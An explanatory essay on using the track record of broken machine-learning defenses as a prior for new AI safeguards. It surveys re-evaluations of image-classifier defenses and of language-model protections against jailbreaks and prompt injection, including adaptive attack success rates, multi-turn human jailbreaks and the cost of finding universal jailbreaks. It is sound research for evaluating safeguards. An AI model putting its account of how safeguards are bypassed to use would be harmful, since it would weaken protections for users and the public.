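# The Record of Broken AI Defenses as a Prior for New Safeguards

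## What counts as a safeguard, a break and a base rate

Companies that build large AI models use safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter on inputs or outputs, monitoring of use, or the closing of accounts. Before or after a release, developers pay or invite people to attack these safeguards, which is called red teaming, and then publish the results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming had produced no "universal" jailbreak, which is roughly one method that defeats the safeguard across a whole subject. More recently, Anthropic, the company behind that work, wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for its model Claude Fable 5.1.

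Researchers have proposed defenses for machine-learning models for well over a decade, and other researchers have broken most of the ones they attacked seriously. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the field has a history of publishing defenses after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to defeat them. If a developer announces that a new safeguard survived its red teaming, how much should the failure of earlier defenses lower our confidence in the safeguard?

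### Attacks and safeguards

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually studied this problem under an exact rule for what the attacker may do, such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range.

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who plants text in a web page, email or file that the model will process for the user, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.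 The track record contains all three kinds of attack, and people disagree about how much evidence a failure against one kind provides about another.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards prevent people with access to the model from getting harmful behavior out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from reaching it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A "defense" is, more narrowly, a safeguard or robustness method that a research paper proposes along with a claim about what it resists. Most of the track record concerns defenses, although most of the current worry is about the safeguards that companies run.

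Companies often run a production classifier, a trained filter that operates on a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer). The classifier scores each exchange for harmfulness, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to screen the prompt and another to score the answer as the model produced it, so that the system could stop the answer midway. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

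A stricter classifier threshold catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes to be benign, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. The company also uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, so a result for the classifier alone doesn't show how well the whole system works.

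### What it takes to break one

A break is an attack that produces the outcome a defense claimed to prevent, within the defense's stated threat model, and often enough to invalidate the claim. The threat model is the set of assumptions about what attackers know, what they can see and what resources they have. If a paper claims robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, an attack that repaints half the image does not count as a break. Claims about language models rarely have such a clear boundary, which is one reason the AI Security Institute asks developers to name the threat actors they have in mind.

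"Often enough" refers to the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack works. The two denominators can give very different numbers for the same safeguard. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A chance of one half at *n* = 10 would make *p* a little under 7%, and the same attacker would have a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and developers ban accounts, but a success rate still means very little without the number of attempts.

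Evaluators also have to define a successful attack. This was easy with image classifiers, because the label was either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that judging whether free-form text is harmful is subjective. Researchers commonly leave that judgment to another language model, they note, and many such graders count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues instead compared answers with those of an unguarded model. When they counted answers with at least half the unguarded model's level of detail, no participant got all ten target questions answered. When they required a similar level of detail, no participant got more than six answered.

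The design of the test matters at least as much as the grading. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks not adjusted to the defense, often a public collection that worked on older models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defense and keeps adjusting it. The two can give very different results. MetaSecAlign, a defense against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search in the same setting.

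Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they can see all of the model's parameters. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see what comes back, which may include the model's numerical scores or only its final answer. NIST uses "gray-box" for the wide range of cases in between. Access to the parameters and knowledge of the design don't always go together. An attacker may have read a full description of a filter and still see only the deployed system's replies.

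Finally, breaks differ in breadth. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific harmful information. They single it out because a non-expert attempting a long technical process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers, so a trick that works on one question has limited use. A narrow jailbreak works on only a few requests. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a response that the classifier should have blocked but that falls within the safety margin, where harm is unlikely.

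These boundaries are not standard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of current models by the research group FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize whether a jailbreak gets answers to all eight of their target questions, so an attack could meet the first standard but not the second. A high success rate does not establish universality, because an attacker might reach 100% by tailoring a separate input to each request. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and has circulated a draft of one.

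### From track record to prior

A prior is the probability we give a claim before considering evidence about the particular case. We often set it using a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class.

Suppose 40% of twelve-year-old cars fail their annual inspection on the first attempt. Then 40% is a sensible prior for a particular twelve-year-old car failing, and the seller's report that it drives well is new evidence. How much that test drive should change our estimate depends on its detection power, the probability that it would find a fault if there were one. A drive around the block would reveal a slipping clutch but probably miss a corroded brake line. For a safeguard, detection power is the probability that a test would find a break if one existed within a given budget, and a standard formula combines it with the prior. The prior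 also depends on which cars we count. This car belongs to several groups, such as cars of its age, cars of its model and cars with one careful owner, and each group may have a different failure rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Applied to safeguards, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The makers of past defenses claimed that they were robust, usually with test results in support.
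2. Nearly all of the defenses that somebody then attacked properly, with the defense in mind and with enough effort, failed.
3. The new safeguard is like those defenses in the respects that matter.
4. So the new safeguard will probably fail too.

The argument is inductive, so its premises could all be true and the safeguard could still hold. The first premise provides some of the support for the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, and the makers of most had originally reported rates near zero. A near-zero result in the maker's own tests therefore does little on its own to separate a new safeguard from the ones that broke, though a harder test could do more.

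The argument can be disputed in three places. The first is the count in premise 2, which includes only defenses "that somebody then attacked properly". Attackers may have favored weak targets. The count is also "nearly all" rather than all, and some approaches have held up. For adversarial examples, NIST lists three: adversarial training (training the model on attacks generated along the way), randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input, which gives a provable guarantee for small changes) and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation.

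Another is premise 3's assumption that the new safeguard is like the ones already broken. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked research defenses one at a time, whereas a company may run several layers, watch for suspicious accounts and retrain its filters after each discovery. But four of their twelve targets were filters placed around a model, which is the same general idea as a production classifier, and automated attacks succeeded against them at rates from 71% to above 90%. Differences can also make a new safeguard easier to break. Rando and colleagues argue that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers were, because almost any text can be an attack and harm has no precise definition. If they are right, a prior based on the older image record may be too favorable to new safeguards for language models.

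The remaining dispute is over the word "fail", which appears in premise 2 and in the conclusion. The argument works only if the word means the same thing in both places.

### Three senses of "will fail"

In the weakest sense, a safeguard is broken if at least one input gets at least one response that the safeguard should have stopped. Hardly anyone denies that such bypasses exist. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in Claude Fable 5. Any safeguard on a widely used model is therefore almost certain to be broken in this sense, and the track record adds little to what developers already concede.

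A stronger claim is that a universal jailbreak exists. When Anthropic made that concession on June 30, 2026, it also reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The two statements are compatible, and a headline that the model "can be jailbroken" does not contradict the second. But failing to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their system through a bounty program, and no participant got it to answer all the target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. More than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the final version found no universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that one is hard to find but weaker evidence that none exists.

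The third claim is that an attacker with a given budget will find a universal jailbreak. The budget includes money, hours, skill, access and the number of tries before the developer closes the account. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one by random search over known techniques cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques were universal, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that experts put together. Neither method found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models they could give only a lower bound on the cost of finding one, "if it exists". That bound applies only to attackers who follow their method, which leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. Such attacks account for most of the breaks in the academic record.

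Each of these claims implies the weaker ones before it. If an attacker will find a universal jailbreak for $300, then one exists, and if one exists, so does some bypass. The probability therefore falls, or at best stays the same, from "some bypass exists" to "a universal jailbreak exists" to "this attacker will find one". Because the weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, a base rate for the first is too high to use unadjusted for the third. Nasr and colleagues say explicitly that they assumed an attacker with large computing resources and tested whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. Using their twelve broken defenses to forecast whether a criminal with a laptop and a free weekend will succeed requires a further premise about the effort needed, which their experiments were not designed to measure.

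## Re-evaluations of defenses for image classifiers

The oldest part of the record comes from image classifiers. In four studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-attacked defenses that others had published, mostly with white-box access. They mainly used three public image collections: MNIST (small gray images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker alters each one within the allowed limit. Clean accuracy is the same share for unaltered images.

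### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from the first seven papers to propose them, so their sample included nearly all the detectors proposed by then. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained parameters.

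Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their makers had reported, even against the first attacker, because the general-purpose attack was stronger. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images.

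The attacker with full knowledge broke all ten defenses. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The standard for a break was fairly strict, since the altered CIFAR-10 images had to fool both the classifier and the detector while looking unchanged to a person.

One scheme failed because it relied on a feature specific to MNIST. It used a real statistical difference between natural and altered digits, but the difference came from the blank border around the digits, where pixels in natural images are almost always exactly zero and the attacks of the time left faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and altered ones.

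The best detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Attackers needed changes about five times as large to beat it on CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". Their first tailored attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images, and if they had stopped there, the study would have listed the detector as having withstood attack. They beat it only after changing what the attack searched for.

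### Gradients, and how a defense can hide them

A classifier's loss on an image is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient and use it to search for a small change that produces a wrong label, adjusting the image in small steps that raise the loss.

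A defense can stop this search by making the gradient useless, without removing the images that fool the classifier. For example, a filter might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. An attacker who estimates the gradient in some other way can still find images close to the original that fool the classifier.

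Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and looked for it in one year's papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, leaving out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Some used operations such as rounding that break the gradient, some used randomness that changes it at every attempt, and some used chains of computation so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

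The attacks completely broke six of those seven, leaving robust accuracy between 0% and 9%. One of the six was a detection method whose makers had not meant it as a full defense. The attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, was only partly successful, working on 45% of MNIST digits. The other two of the nine used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what their makers had claimed.

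When a defense hides gradients, its own test results tend to show signs of it. An attacker who sees everything (white-box) should do at least as well as one who sees less (black-box), and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. If results violate these rules, the test was probably too weak. Thermometer encoding is a defense that recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. In its original paper, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached roughly 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

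### Why the makers' own tests missed the breaks

The simple explanation for the failures in 2017 was that almost nobody tested a new defense with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defenses had such a test in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but they reported on every defense they initially selected.

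All thirteen fell below their claimed robustness. Authors of twelve of the papers replied and confirmed the results. The size of the fall varied a great deal:

- A set of classifiers trained to disagree with one another went from 48% robust accuracy to 0%.
- A defense designed to destroy the gradient on purpose went from 50% to 0.16%.
- ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, went from 50% to 32% in its adversarially trained version.
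- A set of adversarially trained detectors, one per class, went from 55% to 37% when used as a classifier.

One of the thirteen defenses protected speech recognition rather than images, and attacking it required a distortion of 46 units instead of 41. "Thirteen out of thirteen" is therefore the number of defenses whose claims were refuted, and a few of them still provided some robustness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, though, most added none over an undefended baseline.

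The developers' tests had failed for rather ordinary reasons. The original attack on the disagreeing classifiers took only ten steps. Tripling the step size alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the search for 250 steps cut it to 10%. The developers of another defense had left a standard operation out of their attack code, and the same omission weakened the defense itself. Others had reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

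The class-by-class detectors are a harder case. Their developers seemed to have done everything right, even designing an attack specifically against them, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to hold. But that attack tried to fool every detector at once when fooling one was enough, which wasted much of the change to the image that the rules allowed.

Developers sometimes judged stronger attacks infeasible. One defense in the ICLR 2018 sample randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers dismissed an attack that accounted for many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

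Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses with existing techniques, so they blamed the way the original tests were carried out rather than a lack of tools. Skill probably mattered too, since Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of the four studies and the later work by Nasr and colleagues on language models. Robustness is also harder to establish than to refute, because one successful attack refutes it, while the maker of a defense has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. In these samples, the makers' own attacks were poor at detecting flaws.

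Re-evaluations still break defenses for image classifiers. A defense called AAA distorts the scores that a black-box attacker sees without changing the predicted label. After a reviewer's comments, its first version was found to be vulnerable, and its developers replaced it with one that they said resisted adaptive attacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, reduced the replacement's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet. They then proposed their own defense, which they say resists adaptive attacks.

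### A standard attack

One way to make results depend less on who does the testing is to give every defense the same test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack. A defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, using the models or code they could get from the makers.

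Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored lower than their makers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8, but it was under 7 points for about two thirds of the 49. These figures are new measurements of robust accuracy, not a count of broken models. A fall from 64% to zero means that a model is broken, but a fall from 47% to 44% means only that its makers slightly overstated its robustness.

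AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The defense that deliberately destroyed its gradient kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 0.16% under the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it. They argue that no automated tool can replace an attack built for the particular defense. Croce and Hein don't claim that AutoAttack can, and they recommend it as a minimum test. A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and may be far above it for an unusual design.

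### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted best of all these approaches. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the standard version in 2018. Ordinary training picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss ℓ over labeled images (x, y) as small as possible. Adversarial training solves a nested problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

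The inner maximization represents the attack, a search for the change δ to image x that most raises the loss of the current model F without moving any pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimization then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on those worst-case images. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses the best change that a gradient search finds, and the two steps alternate many thousands of times.

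Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find changes that the training never encountered. The evidence for it is that skilled researchers have attacked it for years without much effect. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the Madry model at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and AutoAttack later lowered the reported figure from 47.04% to 44.04%. The other defense from ICLR 2018 that survived, a variant called cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that limit. Both teams had tested with strong attacks, so their claims were modest. The Madry model's claim of partial robustness held up, but the model still mislabels more than half of the images under attack, so it is not an example of a defense that stopped the attacker.

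Adversarial training also has drawbacks. The Madry model's clean accuracy is 87%, while Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network to 95% on the same data. Every training step requires an attack, which multiplies the computation. The robustness also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, so a model trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection against other kinds. It also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. ME-Net and the gradient-destroying defense were both less robust than adversarial training alone, even though they included it. For ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the training attack was too weak.

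### Randomized smoothing and other certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing, the most general way to obtain one, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the label the classifier assigns most often. A small change to the original image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often the classifier assigns each label.

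In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far this protection extends. If the winning label comes up with probability at least *p*, and *p* is greater than one half, then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the ordinary straight-line distance computed over all the pixel values. *R* is the certified radius, and each image has its own.

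The certified radii are small. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a label that wins 90% of the votes, *R* is about 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally could move each by about 1.5/255 before leaving the certified region. The usual test allows 8/255. More noise would widen the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognize, which lowers both *p* and the clean accuracy. Estimating *p* reliably can take thousands of noisy copies per image, and the certificate still has a small chance of error. A certified label can also be incorrect, because the certificate only shows that the label will not change within the radius.

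Other certified methods prove a minimum robust accuracy by analyzing the network's arithmetic directly. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's sample, the developers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy under their own attacks, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. The proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and no future attack within the permitted image changes can push it below that minimum. Purely empirical defenses offer no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with larger permitted changes, however, certified methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training in 2020.

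Researchers have also attacked certified defenses with the "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but still look natural to a person. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes it as breaking these defenses, but it doesn't count as a break because it falls outside their threat model, and the proof still holds. The attack does show that the limit in the proof is a poor stand-in for what people would want protection from.

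### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers, mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers created it because more than 3,000 papers had left it unclear which defenses work. They exclude some designs that would defeat AutoAttack artificially, such as classifiers whose gradients are zero. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much clean accuracy robust models give up, the leaderboard lists 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 for changes of up to 8/255.

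Defenses in that setting have improved slowly. The Madry model of 2018 scores 44%, and the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, which used extra training data, scored just under 60%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74%, using larger networks and synthetic training images. Much of the gain seems to come from scale and data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a comparison on a mid-sized network, where a method from the same year has 86% accuracy on clean images and 48% under the strongest attack tested, not far above the 2018 result.

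After more than a decade of work on a small benchmark with exact limits on the attacker, even a model with 74% accuracy under attack fails on about one image in four. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the robustness of vision in current commercial models that handle both images and text as "still largely unsolved".

The four studies used different samples and different standards for a break, so adding up their counts takes some care.

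| Study | Sample | Number attacked | Number broken | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | All detectors in the first seven papers on detection | 10 | 10, one of them "not completely" | None |
| Athalye and colleagues | All ICLR 2018 defenses claiming white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | 7 (6 fully, 1 partly) | Adversarial training and cascade adversarial training |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Recent defenses from three conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea | 13 | 13 fell below their claims | None at the claimed level; a few kept partial robustness |
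| Croce and Hein | Models they could obtain from recent conference papers | 49 without randomness, plus a smaller randomized group | No count of breaks; 48 of the 49 scored below the reported figure, 13 of them by more than 10 points | Adversarial training and its variants, mostly within a few points of the reported figure |

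## Re-evaluations of defenses for language models

By 2020 nearly every new defense for image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test, but researchers working on language models mostly did not run such tests. They tested new defenses against fixed collections of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attack programs with little compute and without adjusting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

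Most of the re-evaluations use one of two kinds of test. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model helps with a request it should have refused. AgentDojo simulates an agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a calendar to carry out a user's task. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction planted by the attacker.

### Twelve defenses in four families

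Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, so the twelve are not a random sample. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. Only one attack, the second of two on the defense RPO, needed white-box access. The others used the system's replies, sometimes with numerical scores.

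Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage automatically optimized against known jailbreaks. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against RPO, attacks with access to scores succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests, and attacks with white-box access succeeded on 96%.

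Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, in every case tried against StruQ and, as mentioned, 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses to adversarial training for images before the Madry model, when the training attacks were also weak or fixed in advance.

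Four more defenses are filters that look for injected instructions: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score. PIGuard held up best, but adaptive search still had a 71% success rate against it.

The last two defenses assume that the attacker doesn't know something. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while reading the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defense missed almost no attacks, including some adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker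 knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time when they knew its full design.

Seven of the defenses can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested each with several models. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for two of those models, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the first model.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
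|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks, so blocking a lot of legitimate work doesn't by itself make a defense robust.

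The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted adaptive search about as well as Gemini with PIGuard. Some defenses also helped GPT-5 Mini noticeably. For example, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would produce high attack success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

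The researchers warn against using their figures to rank defenses, because they followed each original paper's test setup and the setups differ. They aimed to show that published evaluations are misleading, and they gave the attacker a generous budget of up to 800 queries per scenario. The median number of queries before the first success was below 100 in every pairing of model and defense except one. That count understates the total effort because it leaves out the researchers' own work in building the attack.

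### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could see the agent's actions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, but together they beat every challenge.

In 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The comparison favors the participants, since they got credit for a scenario if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

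Individual submissions usually failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. MELON lowered the success rate on five of the six models in that challenge, so it made attacks harder, but it did not stop attackers permanently. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, perhaps because different people attacked the defended and undefended versions.

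The collective figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether anyone will get through. The rate per submission matters more if the developer can close an account after a few failed attempts, which was not part of the competition.

### Other teams and overlapping targets

Teams without Carlini have had similar results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on an agent built from one small open model, and six of them on an agent built from another, using 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense.

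Without any defense, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the first agent and 9% on the second. The defenses mostly lowered those rates, to as low as 12% on the first agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in all fourteen combinations of agent and defense. On the second agent, they therefore succeeded far more often against every defense than ordinary attacks did with no defense in place.

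Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked each defense alone, did not test attackers with less access, and left out some known types of defense. They also used their own versions of several defenses, such as a warning in the prompt, so more careful versions might have done somewhat better.

Several later studies returned to the same defenses. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarize work by another team that raised the attack success rate against StruQ to about 100% on one benchmark. Against SecAlign, a related defense, the same team reached 88% on that benchmark but only 46% on another. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports milder results. On a small open model, the highest attack success rate against each defense averaged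 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the defenses that did best on the static tests. The attacks were black-box, and the adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable. The paper also proposes a competing defense, so its measurements of the others warrant some caution.

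### Repeated tests of Circuit Breakers, and JBShield

Different teams have attacked Circuit Breakers since 2024, with very different results. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defense, which is designed to interrupt a model while the model is producing a harmful answer. It works on the model's internal activations, so it should not depend on recognizing a particular jailbreak. In the original tests, single-turn attacks that were not used in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

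A general-purpose automated attack in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) did no better, succeeding on 10 of 520 requests. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation worked much more often. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a 54.2% success rate for automated attacks of this kind, only slightly below the rate for the same model without the defense. The automated graders sometimes misjudged success, so the true figure may be lower.

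The defense failed completely against attackers with full access to the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an earlier re-evaluation that made three changes to the makers' white-box test and reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% without white-box access. The 2% from a generic attack and the 100% from an adaptive one are both correct measurements of the same defense, although the base models differed.

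Skilled people also broke these defenses through ordinary conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red teamers a chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt. The red teamers attacked Circuit Breakers, two other open defenses and Cygnet, a closed system from the company that developed Circuit Breakers. Against the three open defenses, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Cygnet's developer had reported a 0% attack success rate, but the red teamers reached 70.4%. A successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

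The developers had mostly tested single-turn attacks, while over 91% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. These multi-turn attacks count as breaks if the developers claimed general robustness, because they refute that claim. If the developers claimed only single-turn robustness, the attacks show that the claim was too narrow to be useful for a chatbot.

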